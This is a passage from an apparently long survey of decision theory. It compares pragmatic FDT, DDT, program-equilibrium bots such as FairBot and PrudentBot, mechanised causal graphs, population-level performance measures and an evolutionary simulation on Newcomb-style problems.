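DDT does not pass the test in every problem. Suppose the boxes are transparent and a perfect predictor considers what the agent would do if it saw that both boxes were full. Committing to leave the $1,000 then scores 1,000, while having that policy without committing to it scores 1,000,000. A DDT agent would therefore pay a great deal for the commitment, just as Yudkowsky and Soares's evidential agent would pay for a blindfold.

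The test also has less force against causal theorists than it may seem to, because someone who thinks an act's rationality depends only on what it can still cause will not count a wish for commitments as a fault.

For anyone who does count it as a fault, the reply makes the comparison possible without logical counterfactuals, though it still relies on an assumption about predictors. Kosoy's definition requires that whenever the agent considers some distribution possible for an agent that has committed to a policy, it also considers a corresponding distribution possible for an agent that follows the policy freely. A predictor who foresees behaviour accurately meets this condition. If the predictor trusted only signed contracts, every agent would do better to sign one, and wanting to sign would not count against any theory.

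## Pragmatic functional decision theory and programs that read each other

An agent could investigate whether each predictor foresees its behaviour, and rely on that connection only as far as the evidence supports it. In 2026 an academic decision theorist proposed a rule of this kind, *pragmatic functional decision theory* (p-FDT), in reply to critics of FDT such as MacAskill and Schwarz. The theorist concedes that FDT lacks a definition of when two algorithms are the same, and tries to manage without one. A p-FDT agent follows CDT unless it finds a process elsewhere in the world that matches its own decision process, and it can gain from the match.

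### The four steps

1. The agent works out which act CDT recommends and what that act is worth. This is the baseline.
2. It searches the world for processes that probably match its own way of deciding, such as a copy of itself or a predictor's simulation.
3. For each candidate, it finds the policy with the highest expected utility, on the assumption that choosing its own policy also sets the matching process. It weights this result by the probability that the match is real. With the remaining probability, the world behaves as the causal baseline implies and ignores the agent's choice.
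4. If the best policy for some match is worth more than the baseline, the match is *exploitable*. The agent adopts the most valuable such policy, and if there is none it does what CDT recommends.

### Matching by relabelling

The matching relation is an *isomorphism*. Let f be the agent's policy and g the other process. They match if there is a reversible translation α between their inputs and another, β, between their outputs, such that for every input x

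g(α(x)) = β(f(x))

Translating the input and running the other process then gives the same result as running one's own process and translating the output. For MacAskill's two calculators, α leaves each sum unchanged and β adds or removes the minus sign. The calculators match regardless of what the sign means in the foreign country, so the agent doesn't have to decide whether they really run the same algorithm.

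Two processes may match only coarsely or partially. When two calculators are compared, every way of typing "2 + 2" counts as one input, and a key that only one of them has can be left out. Two thermostats from rival firms may share no circuitry and still match, because both turn on the heating below a set temperature. An agent that cannot look inside a process can feed it many inputs and search for one on which it differs from the other. If a predictor claims a good record, the agent can run randomised trials to check whether it is relying on a trait that merely correlates with the decision.

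MacAskill also worried that part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. The reply is that a match counts only if the agent can exploit it, which requires knowing how a change of policy would change the economy. Nobody has described such a match, so the example poses no practical problem, but the reply makes the right choice depend on which matches the agent can find.

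The advice can also depend on how coarse the match is. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes 1,000 identical agents with serial numbers from 1 to 1,000. Each may pay $1 to volunteer, and if anyone volunteers, everyone who did not gets $1,000,000. An agent that ignores the numbers concludes that either all volunteer or none do, so it does not volunteer. An agent that takes the numbers into account can adopt the policy "volunteer only if my number is 1", which is worth about $999,000 on average before it learns its number. Agent 1 then pays $1 and gets nothing. The agents must also all settle on this policy rather than the equally good "volunteer only if my number is 2".

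### A simulator, a gene and a copy

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem may be running a perfect simulation of the agent. Let q be the probability that it is, and b the probability that the opaque box is full if it is not.

One box: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × b × $1,000,000

Both boxes: q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × (b × $1,000,000 + $1,000)

One-boxing is better by q × $1,000,000 − $1,000, whatever b is. The agent should therefore take one box if it thinks the match is more than 0.1% likely to be real.

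Suppose the predictor only checks for a gene that has a 99.9% correlation with two-boxing. To establish a match between its decision and its gene, the agent would need to see the gene change with the decision, but genes do not change that way. So the agent takes both boxes and hopes that it has the right gene. An evidential agent who cannot detect the gene in some other way takes one box.

An agent facing its twin has the same payoffs as in the simulator case, so it cooperates if the twin is more than 0.1% likely to be a real match. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used for Meulemans and colleagues' agents, and a 50% chance that a player who doesn't match cooperates, the threshold is 3/7, the same as for their evidential agents. The calculation here is the same under pragmatic functional and evidential decision theory, but the two theories differ on which correlations count.

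These thresholds come from comparing two acts under the same match. Read literally, step 4 instead compares one of them with the causal baseline, so the agent's choice can depend on what it expects to do. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate, and the agent is sure of the match and expects to take one box. One-boxing is worth $990,000. The causal baseline holds the contents of the box fixed, which makes two-boxing worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $991,000, so the match is not exploitable and the agent takes both boxes. If it had expected to take both, the baseline would have been $11,000 and it would have taken one. The obvious repair is to evaluate the causal act under the match as well, which makes two-boxing worth $11,000 in either case.

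Defaulting to CDT has its own drawback. If Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller of boxes based her predictions on past purchases, without simulating anyone, a p-FDT agent would find no match, follow CDT and buy a box at an expected loss.

MacAskill objected that FDT's advice must change abruptly somewhere between a mindless mechanism and a competent predictor. The p-FDT paper accepts this and adds that the advice can change back. An agent that can tell whether it is in the simulation would take one box there and both boxes in reality, for $1,001,000. Weighting by q makes the change less mysterious, because the expected values shift gradually and only the choice flips, at q = 0.1%. But q measures uncertainty about whether a match exists, so it doesn't help when everyone knows exactly how a crude predictor works and disagrees about whether it is enough like the agent to count as a match.

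### Does choosing a policy set anything else?

The assumption in step 3, that choosing one's own policy "also sets" the matching process, looks like an intervention.

A defender can read this as ordinary inference. The claim that two processes match is a hypothesis, which has a probability and can be supported by evidence like any other. If it is true, "I take one box" and "the simulation takes one box" are either both true or both false. An agent that doesn't yet know what it will do can infer the second from the first by conditioning, without asking what arithmetic would be like if its function had another value. The author also points out that a false supposition leads to a contradiction only if the agent reasons far enough from it. Fixed standards for what counts as a match are meant to stop the agent before it reaches one. CDT avoids contradictions in a similar way, by treating the act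 as independent of its causes.

The gene makes this reading hard to maintain. Conditioning on taking one box also makes the good gene more likely, yet p-FDT ignores that. To ignore it, the agent must let its policy vary while its genes stay as they are, and let only the matching process vary along with the policy. An FDT agent does the same when she intervenes on the output of her function. The author admits as much, and says that an agent with a match in effect has an operator that, in the notation above, is

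do(f, β ∘ f ∘ α⁻¹)

This sets the agent's policy to f and the other process to the translated version of f. A predictor could defeat it by rewarding the agent for choosing its second-best option.

The impossible supposition can also return when an agent works out from its code that it takes one box and then evaluates taking both. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, jessicata (2026) argues that such suppositions, for example that a program returns a value it does not return, have no well-defined consequences, and that FDT therefore cannot be made precise. If so, limits on the agent's reasoning only hide the problem.

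The tests also can't distinguish programs that merely behave alike from programs that are causally linked. Suppose two firms independently write chess programs that always choose the same move. The programs match on every input anyone tries, but rewriting one would leave the other unchanged. If a predictor instead builds a simulation by copying the agent's code, the simulation would change with the code. Only in the copying case does the agent's choice support "also sets" in the ordinary causal sense. For the independently written programs, the agent needs FDT's idea that both depend on one abstract function. So p-FDT keeps the intervention but improves the evidence for deciding where to intervene, a problem Yudkowsky and Soares had left open.

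### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists can model matching processes without asking whether two algorithms are the same. In a *program equilibrium*, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code before acting, and neither player can do better by submitting a different one. As Critch explains, this is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs.

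The simplest cooperative example goes back to J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee in the 1980s. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. With the twins' payoffs, a player whose opponent submits CliqueBot gets $1,000,000 by submitting it too and at most $1,000 by submitting anything else.

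Such a player assumes that the opponent's *program* is fixed but that its act depends on what she submits. This dependence is causal, because the program reads her code. A causal agent choosing a program would therefore choose CliqueBot, without supposing that any program returns something it does not return. CliqueBot's weakness is that it cooperates only with identical text, so if someone adds an irrelevant comment to one copy, both defect.

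### Cooperation through proofs

Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that recognise a cooperative opponent however it is written. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in Peano arithmetic (PA), that its opponent cooperates with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. A proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. They can be written in different programming languages and can even use certain incompatible sets of axioms. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) presents a pair of FairBots as a Nash equilibrium. If one player switches to a program that defects, the other player's FairBot has no proof of cooperation, so it defects too.

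FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could safely gain another $1,000 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues think this is a mistake. They imagine a person with a cold whose virus could have mutated into something worse but didn't. The virus has technically "cooperated", but nobody thinks the patient should help it spread in return by infecting friends.

Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove two things:

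- in PA, that its opponent cooperates with it
- in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, that its opponent defects against a program that always defects

The second condition excludes programs that cooperate with everyone. It needs the extra axiom because FairBot defects against a constant defector only if PA does not prove that the defector cooperates. An inconsistent PA would prove that, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates. If everything PA proves is true, neither FairBot nor PrudentBot ever cooperates with an opponent that defects.

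Both are *modal agents*, programs whose actions depend only on what can be proved about how the opponent behaves towards them and towards certain simpler programs. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent treats two opponents alike if PA proves that they behave alike, even if their code differs. CliqueBot is not a modal agent because it responds to differences in code.

A modal agent does not use assumptions about how its opponent would respond if the agent acted differently. FairBot searches for a proof of what the opponent actually does. PrudentBot also checks what the opponent does against a constant defector, but a program's output on another input is an ordinary mathematical fact. These programs avoid logical counterfactuals because they do not compare their own possible acts. Someone has to choose their rule for them, and Barasz and colleagues found no modal agent that is best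 overall. If two modal agents behave differently towards some modal opponent, a third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

### Cooperation through simulation

A program could simply run its opponent and copy what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld's remedy in 2019 was a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and every program above it then cooperates too. If ε is 5%, the chain contains 19 simulations on average. A program that always defects would earn only

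0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000

against Oesterheld's program, compared with $1,000,000 for cooperating.

The player here assumes that the opponent responds to her as it does in the simulation, much as a player in a repeated game responds to the previous round. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) develops this comparison with repeated games and explains why the method works badly with three players. Each program must simulate two others, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is 5%, that average is 1.9, and the number of simulations tends to grow exponentially.

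### Players who can be seen through

Program equilibrium requires every program to be visible to the others. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) requires only that a player believe she might reveal her decision. In its example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued brings a large penalty p. Each firm believes that a decision to sue would leak with probability ε, and that the other firm would then sue too. Suing therefore gains r but adds an expected penalty of pε, so neither firm sues if pε exceeds r.

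With a reward of $1,000 and a penalty of $1,000,000, this is the twins' dilemma again, and the firms hold back if the chance of a leak is above 0.1%. A p-FDT agent starts to cooperate at the same probability of a match. The formula is the same because in both cases the other player makes the same choice as the agent with some probability and otherwise chooses independently. A causal agent can accept Halpern and Pass's version because a leak causally affects the other player's choice.

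In their model, each player has beliefs about what everyone would do if she switched strategies, including any chain of reactions. Ordinary game theory is the special case where she believes nobody else would change. The model therefore uses counterfactuals explicitly, but they are not impossible ones, because nothing in the model logically determines the player's strategy.

This freedom means that the theory rules out few strategies. A strategy is irrational under every set of such beliefs only if its best possible payoff is below the worst possible payoff of some alternative. Neither choice in the twins' dilemma is ruled out, because cooperation can bring $1,000,000, while defection can bring as little as $1,000 or as much as $1,001,000. Halpern and Pass show which choices rational players could make, but which one a particular player makes depends on that player's beliefs about being seen.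 *Translucent Players* (2014) makes those beliefs more definite by assigning a probability to the other player detecting a switch.

### Is a predictor another player?

p-FDT distinguishes predictors of what an agent *will* do from predictors of what it *would* do in a situation that may never arise. In MacAskill's Bomb case, the note announcing a bomb is informative only with the second kind. If the predictor writes the note first and then simulates the agent reading it, the same note appears whether or not she plants a bomb. For the note to be informative, she must leave the note and the bomb only for agents who would take the right box on seeing the note. According to p-FDT, such a predictor turns a decision problem into a game.

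In the ransom example, an extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100. If the company refuses to pay, it loses far more than $100, but the extortionist also loses something, such as wasted effort and police attention. The extortionist therefore predicts how companies would respond and attacks only those it expects to pay. A company that follows causal decision theory would pay, so it gets attacked. A company that follows FDT would refuse, so it suffers the large loss only when the extortionist predicts wrongly. On this view, taking the left box in Bomb is a rare case in which a good policy loses.

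Others have made similar suggestions. Nicolas Macé describes a perfect predictor as the follower in a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and the follower sees the move and makes the best reply. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a correspondent guesses that game theorists would solve these problems correctly if given detailed enough specifications.

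The ransom example explains why refusing can be a sensible policy, but the explanation depends largely on a cost that is absent from Bomb. Suppose a refused attack costs the extortionist $20. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the company is more than one-sixth likely to pay, so a policy of refusing deters attacks. If a refused attack costs nothing, any chance of payment makes attacking worthwhile. The predictor in MacAskill's Bomb is dead and has no stake in the outcome. One can always invent preferences that make her behaviour a best reply, but they would only restate the rule she follows.

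Game theory also has no single standard for judging refusal. In a Stackelberg game the leader is committed to her move, but a causal theorist denies that a company that has already been attacked is committed to its move. If the company can still choose, the usual test is *subgame perfection*, which requires each player's plan to remain best at every point the game could reach. After an attack, paying $100 is better than losing the data, so the company pays and the extortionist, foreseeing this, attacks. The ransom game thus contains the same disagreement as the original problem, over whether to judge the policy or the act. The p-FDT paper accepts this and expresses doubt that the word "rational" can settle it.

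It is also unclear what p-FDT itself recommends. Suppose the data are worth $1,000,000, and let q be the probability that the extortionist really predicts the company. Otherwise the extortionist attacks everyone. Before any attack, the policies are worth

Pay: −$100

Refuse: (1 − q) × −$1,000,000

Refusing to pay is better only if q is above 99.99%, while the threshold for taking one box is 0.1%. After an attack, a company that updates on what has happened compares losing $100 with losing $1,000,000, so it pays however good the extortionist's predictions are. The four steps do not specify whether the company should evaluate its policies from before or after an attack.

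## How the proposals compare on the same problems

p-FDT leaves open whether an agent should evaluate its policies from before or after what it has observed, and the other theories disagree about this. They also disagree about which connections between an act and the rest of the world should count. The table shows what follows for six problems. In Parfit's hitchhiker the traveller has already reached town, in counterfactual mugging the coin has landed tails, and the twins are exact copies.

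| Theory | Newcomb | Smoking lesion | Twins | XOR blackmail | Hitchhiker | Mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | both boxes | smoke | defect | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| EDT | one box | abstain* | cooperate | pay | refuse | refuse |
| FDT | one box | smoke | cooperate | refuse | pay | pay |
| Bonanno's material conditionals | both boxes | smoke | defect | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Proof search | one box* | smoke* | cooperate | refuse* | pay* | pay* |
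| Policy-dependent source code | one box* | undefined | cooperate* | refuse* | pay* | pay* |
| Inductive agents (BRIAs) | one box* | abstain* | cooperate | pay | refuse | refuse |
| Embedded Bayesian agents | one box* | abstain* | cooperate* | pay* | refuse | refuse |
| DDT | one box | smoke* | cooperate | refuse | pay* | pay |
| p-FDT | one box* | smoke | cooperate* | refuse* | undefined | undefined |

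An asterisk marks a verdict that needs a further assumption, and "undefined" means the theory as it stands does not determine an act. The other verdicts follow from the theory and the usual statement of the problem, assuming FDT is given its graph of logical dependence. The verdicts for inductive agents describe what they learn over many rounds.

### Where the verdicts differ

CDT and Bonanno's model have identical rows because Bonanno requires the agent to have the same beliefs about his surroundings whichever act he considers. All the other theories can recommend one box in Newcomb's problem, but several do so only under certain conditions. The proof-searching agent needs a world program that returns an average over chance events, including the predictor's errors. An inductive agent needs a predictor who foresees its tests, and an embedded Bayesian agent needs a prior that makes its act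 good evidence about the prediction. An agent that supposes it has different code needs a predictor who responds to what programs do rather than to a routine they contain. A p-FDT agent must find a match that is more than 0.1% likely to be real and also evaluate two-boxing under that match.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, the essay that introduced p-FDT, uses an example to show why causal agents two-box. A predictor runs the agent's algorithm before she chooses, runs it again afterwards, and finally looks at the choice itself. The agent expects the two runs to agree. But her act causes neither result, so she holds both fixed when she imagines choosing differently, even though the second run has not happened yet. A causal agent who knows her own habits can still be 99% sure that the predictor is right about her, but she doesn't use this when she compares her options. The essay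 therefore goes too far when it concludes that a causal agent cannot believe in reliable predictors of herself.

In the smoking lesion problem, the verdict often depends on the probabilities someone gives the agent. Suppose a DDT agent's set contains one distribution in which it smokes and one in which it abstains, and both give the lesion a probability of 50%. Smoking then scores 500,000 and abstaining 501,000, where lower is better, so the agent smokes. If the first distribution instead gives the lesion a probability of 90% and the second 10%, as among actual smokers and abstainers, smoking scores 892,000 and abstaining 109,000, so the agent abstains. An embedded Bayesian agent's verdict depends on its prior in the same way. An inductive agent learns to abstain only if its own record contains the correlation, which would require the lesion to come and go between rounds and influence its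 choices. For an agent that supposes it has different code, nobody has specified whether the lesion changes along with the code.

The p-FDT essay argues that the problem is unfair to EDT because the reader knows about the lesion and the EDT agent does not. In the usual version, however, the agent knows everything about the lesion except whether she has it. She still abstains from smoking unless a craving or some other sign has already given her the evidence that her choice would provide.

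In XOR blackmail, the agents that pay are those that treat paying as evidence after they have read the letter. Causal agents refuse because paying does not affect the termites, while proof-searching and DDT agents refuse because the policy of paying looks worse before any letter arrives. Proof-searching and DDT agents do pay the driver and the mugger, although a DDT agent may need many trips before paying the driver looks better. In a comment on *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor explains that she intends her agent with policy-dependent source code to be updateless about observations but not about logic. It should therefore pay a mugger who tossed a real coin, but refuse one who used a digit of π that the agent has since calculated.

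According to the p-FDT essay, an agent falls back on CDT when others try to extort it by predicting what it will do. It therefore refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, since paying would not affect the termites. But in the essay's ransom example, a causal agent typically pays. The essay does not work through counterfactual mugging. For the hitchhiker problem, it notes that a person may be unable to appear trustworthy at will, and may have to make herself genuinely willing to pay by dwelling on her gratitude to the driver. This is sensible advice while she is in the desert, but it does not cover what she should do if the gratitude has worn off by the time she reaches town.

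### Two separate choices

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* gives a way to separate these disagreements. An ordinary causal graph includes the agent's act but need not include how she chooses it. A *mechanised* graph adds a second variable for each ordinary one, which determines how the ordinary variable responds to its causes. The second variable for the act is the agent's decision rule, which specifies an act for every possible observation. The second variable for the prediction determines how the predictor forecasts, and it depends on the agent's rule.

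In Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision rule influences both her act and the prediction. An evidential agent conditions on her act, a causal agent intervenes on it, and an FDT agent intervenes on the rule.

If the boxes are transparent, a further arrow runs from the prediction to the act, because the agent sees the result before choosing. Once she conditions on what she sees, her act cannot tell her anything more about the prediction. With A for the act, R for the rule, o for the observations and U for utility, the formulas are:

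EDT: E[U | A, o]

CDT: E[U | do(A), o]

Updateless EDT: E[U | R]

Updateless CDT and FDT: E[U | do(R)]

The last line covers two theories because they apply the same formula to different graphs. Intervening on one twin's rule also changes the other twin's rule in FDT's graph, but not in updateless CDT's. The paper also defines a version of FDT that updates on its observations, and compares six theories on three problems.

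| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| FDT with updating | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Making any of the first three theories updateless changes its verdict on the transparent boxes but not on the twins. Replacing conditioning with a physical intervention changes the verdict on the twins, whether or not the agent updates. An agent's designer could therefore decide whether the agent should update separately from whether it should use conditioning or physical interventions.

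The problems in the larger table further separate the effects of intervening and becoming updateless. In XOR blackmail, either change stops an evidential agent from paying. In the hitchhiker problem, only becoming updateless makes her pay. In the smoking lesion problem, if the lesion also influences which rule people follow, only intervening makes her smoke.

An "updateless" agent here both evaluates rules instead of acts and stops conditioning on what she has seen. According to the paper, it is hard to find a reasonable problem in which evaluating rules changes what an agent does if she still conditions on her observations. But the ordinary Newcomb's problem is such a problem for causal agents. A causal agent has nothing informative to observe there, yet she takes both boxes if she evaluates acts and only one box if she evaluates rules.

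Bonanno's agent updates on his observations and treats his act as a causal agent would. Inductive and embedded agents also update, but they treat the act as evidence. Proof-searching agents, DDT agents and Taylor's robot evaluate whole policies without updating or intervening. p-FDT agents intervene on their own policy and on whatever matches it, but it is unclear whether they update.

The graphs also show why some transparent problems make no sense. Suppose a predictor must put in the million exactly when the agent will take one box, and the agent's rule is to take both boxes if the million is there and one if it is missing. The predictor is wrong whether or not she puts in the million, so no accurate predictor of this kind can exist. The paper fixes this by making predictions depend on the agent's rule instead of the agent's act. The predictor can then forecast what the agent would do on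 seeing two full boxes, and that forecast can be correct whatever the rule.

### What each theory needs in place of the intervention

The paper on mechanised graphs compares how someone could learn the information each theory requires. For EDT, one could watch similar agents face the problem and record what they saw, did and received. CDT requires an experiment in which someone assigns acts at random, in a way no predictor could have foreseen. For updateless CDT, the experimenter would assign rules instead of acts. FDT requires knowing what follows from an intervention on a mathematical function, and nobody knows of an experiment that would reveal this.

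By this standard, replacing FDT's intervention with a joint probability over acts and outcomes is progress. The paper suggests that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers consider doubtful, such as the smoking lesion. But a program that knows its own rule gives every other rule a probability of zero, so the problem of undefined values returns. Observing other agents helps only if the program still resembles them after studying itself.

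A proof-searching agent starts from a proof system and a description of the world, so nobody has to draw a graph for it. But it can find misleading proofs about acts it does not take. The chicken rule prevents these in the five-and-ten problem but not in the Troll Bridge problem. Taylor's map from policies to source code removes the contradiction completely, but whoever defines the map must still decide which other program the agent would have had and what the rest of the world would then be like.

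Inductive agents come closest to removing the difficulty, because they need only a history of rewards for acts they have performed, not values for acts they leave untried. But they have to keep testing acts that look promising, and their history doesn't help with a decision unlike any they have faced before.

With a prior over universes, an embedded agent can start with expectations about such a decision, and every universe it considers is coherent. But if the agent is certain to cooperate, its expectations about defecting come entirely from the prior or from the limit someone chooses. DDT requires less information than FDT because its set of distributions need not record which policy each one belongs to. Even so, the set can already contain the answer to the disputed question. In the smoking example, whether the agent smokes depends on whether someone made the lesion equally likely in both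 distributions.

p-FDT agents have a list of processes that probably match their own, and they still intervene. The list gives them evidence about where to do it.

### What it means for a theory to do better

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT maximises an agent's utility more reliably than CDT or EDT. Sjölander (2026) objects in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that decision theorists often make such claims without specifying a measure of performance. The measure cannot simply be the expected utility that each theory recommends maximising, because every theory would then win by its own standard.

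Sjölander scores decision theories from the position of a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one theory, perhaps through education. The score of theory d is E(U(d)), the average utility people would have if everyone's theory were set to d. These utilities are objective, but the agents choose using their own subjective models, which may be wrong.

CDT scores at least as well as EDT if the agents' models are correct about whatever their theory tells them to calculate and the theory affects their utility only through their acts. In the smoking lesion problem, for example, evidential agents abstain because smoking and the lesion are correlated in the existing population. Once everyone follows EDT, everyone abstains whether or not they have the lesion. The cancer rate stays the same, and each person has given up a pleasure worth $1,000.

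Sjölander also proposes *personal decision theory*, in which an agent maximises her own expected utility, rather than the population's average, under an intervention. Suppose smoking would be good for 60% of people and bad for 40%, and each person gets 1 for the choice that suits them and 0 for the other. Under CDT, as Sjölander defines it, everyone should smoke, and the average score is 0.6. Under personal decision theory with correct models, each person makes the choice that suits them, and the average is 1. Many causal theorists would say they had always meant the agent's own utility. Sjölander suspects this too, but found no clear statement of it.

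Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption, because a person's decision theory can affect the prediction as well as the act. With $1,000 in the transparent box and $1,000,000 at stake in the other, the score is

E(U(d)) = $1,000 × P(takes both) + $1,000,000 × P(predictor expects one box)

Let Δ be the amount by which switching everyone from EDT to CDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. CDT earns more on average exactly when Δ is below $1,000/$1,000,000, or 0.1%. If the predictor is 99% accurate under both theories, Δ is 98%, and EDT averages $990,000 while CDT averages $11,000. If the predictor looks only at nationality, which doesn't depend on anyone's decision theory, Δ is zero and CDT averages $1,000 more.

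This result makes the disagreement more precise, but the measure is not neutral. It sets people's decision theory from outside and lets the predictions respond, which is an intervention on their rules, so it favours the choices an updateless causal agent would make. A causal theorist who evaluates acts will ask why she should care how she would have done if someone had changed her theory before the prediction.

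The measure also depends on how many people the policy-maker changes. If she changes both twins, a theory that recommends cooperation earns each of them $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. If she changes only one, that twin earns $1,000 more by defecting. Sjölander leaves such interactions out of the models and defers them to later work.

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) concludes that a valid Newcomb problem requires participants who are not all perfectly rational, because perfectly rational people would all make the same choice, whichever choice is rational, and predicting them would be trivial. Sjölander's policy-maker, by contrast, creates a population in which everyone follows one theory. The essay also counts only the money from a single episode, which probably means that nobody may take part twice. If so, an inductive agent could never learn to take one box, and a DDT agent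 could not use repetition to justify paying the driver.

### An evolutionary simulation

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* measures performance in another way, by simulating natural selection. Agents earn utility in games, and those that earn more leave more copies. FDT agents compete with CDT agents and some simpler agents. The paper leaves out EDT agents on the grounds that EDT is flawed and unpopular.

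The first game is a prisoner's dilemma played once by each pair. Both players get 7 if they cooperate and 4 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. The population of 10,000 begins with equal numbers of FDT agents, agents that always defect and agents that always cooperate. The defectors represent CDT, since CDT agents always defect in this game. Before choosing, each agent receives a signal of its opponent's type that is correct 90% of the time.

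In each generation, the program pairs the agents at random 100 times. It then copies 1% of them, favouring high earners, and removes 1%, mostly low earners. It also gives 0.1% a new type at random. An FDT agent works out that it should cooperate only when the signal indicates that its opponent is another FDT agent. The expected payoffs in the first generation are 6.8 for FDT agents, 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators.

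FDT agents came to dominate the population. They also did so in six runs with randomly chosen payoffs, and in a run that began with far more defectors than FDT agents. Without mutation, however, the population in that last case stayed at about nine defectors to one FDT agent. When the signal was at most 60% accurate, FDT agents always defected and had no advantage, but at about 65% accuracy they eventually took over.

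In the second game, 3,000 agents faced two transparent boxes, one containing 1,000 and the other either 10,000 or nothing, with a 99% accurate predictor. An FDT agent averages 9,910 a round and a causal agent 1,100, so FDT agents quickly took over. When the program chose the rewards and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT agents took over in three of six runs. The predictor's lowest accuracy in those three runs was 68.9%.

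In the third game, each player picks a number between 0 and 100 and tries to match two-thirds of the average. With equal numbers of FDT agents, CDT agents and random guessers, FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly two-thirds of the average, and CDT agents guess 23.68. The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. But the program makes CDT agents ignore one another when they estimate the average, which CDT does not require. The paper calls its own treatment of CDT agents shallow.

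These results show that conditional cooperation can spread when agents can recognise each other. They are weaker evidence for FDT as a way of reasoning, because the program stipulates that FDT agents with the same signal make the same choice, and gives the agents this information. An evidential agent with the same probabilities could do the same calculation, and a simple program could cooperate whenever it saw the right signal, without using any theory of choice.

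The simulation also leaves out the most dangerous competitor. Consider a mutant that sends the FDT signal as reliably as a real FDT agent does but always defects. In a population of FDT agents, it would earn

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4

per game, while the FDT agents earn 6.7 from each other. The mutants would spread. FDT's success in the prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on the rule that an agent's signal reflects how it actually decides. This is much the same assumption as the one that makes the predictor in Newcomb's problem reliable.

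The paper proposes using evolution to settle a dispute that philosophical argument has not. But selection favors types with higher average earnings over all the situations they meet, and the two sides' dispute is about whether to judge a choice by that average.

### Acts, policies and commitments

Schwarz and *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* both distinguish rational acts from dispositions that are good to have. One reader of *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* replied that confining decision theory to acts wins the argument by definition. The reader has a point, since the two sides disagree about whether "rational" applies to an act alone or to the policy behind it.

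The AI safety researcher Jesse Clifton argues in a co-written essay that rational choice must rest partly on principles that do not derive from how well an agent performs, or "wins". The comparisons above partly support this, because Sjölander's measure, the simulation and a causal theorist's count of what an act will add from now on all measure how well an agent does. An agent needs some other reason to choose among these measures.

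Much of the disagreement is easier to follow as a dispute about commitments. Almost everyone agrees that if a blackmailer would threaten only people she expects to pay, it is worth committing in advance to refuse. An agent could go further and commit to always doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, it would pay the driver once it reached town. In Bomb, it would take the left box and burn. It would be keeping a commitment that was very likely to turn out well when it was made, and it need not believe that burning is now best for it or that its choice changes the past.

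This makes FDT's strangest verdicts easier to understand, and a causal theorist can accept much of it. People sometimes get up early because they resolved to the night before. Whether anyone could keep such a resolution when facing a live bomb is a psychological question.

But the commitment reading addresses only the choice about updating. To judge which commitments are good, an agent still needs to know what depends on them, and here the theories disagree as before. A causal agent who considers a general commitment today will want it to cover predictors who study her from now on. She gains nothing by extending it to a predictor who scanned her last year, or to a twin who already exists in another room, so she would take both boxes from the predictor and defect against the twin. An evidential agent may extend her commitment to the predictor and the twin, because making it is evidence about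 what they have done.

The reading also leaves a disagreement about people who never committed themselves. Suppose the driver misjudged the traveller and took her to town, though she had never thought about any of this. If the reason to pay is that she committed to it, she has no such reason and may keep her $1,000. FDT tells her to pay anyway. The paper on mechanised graphs explains that an agent who does what she would ideally have committed to can get the same results as if she had committed, even if she never had the chance.
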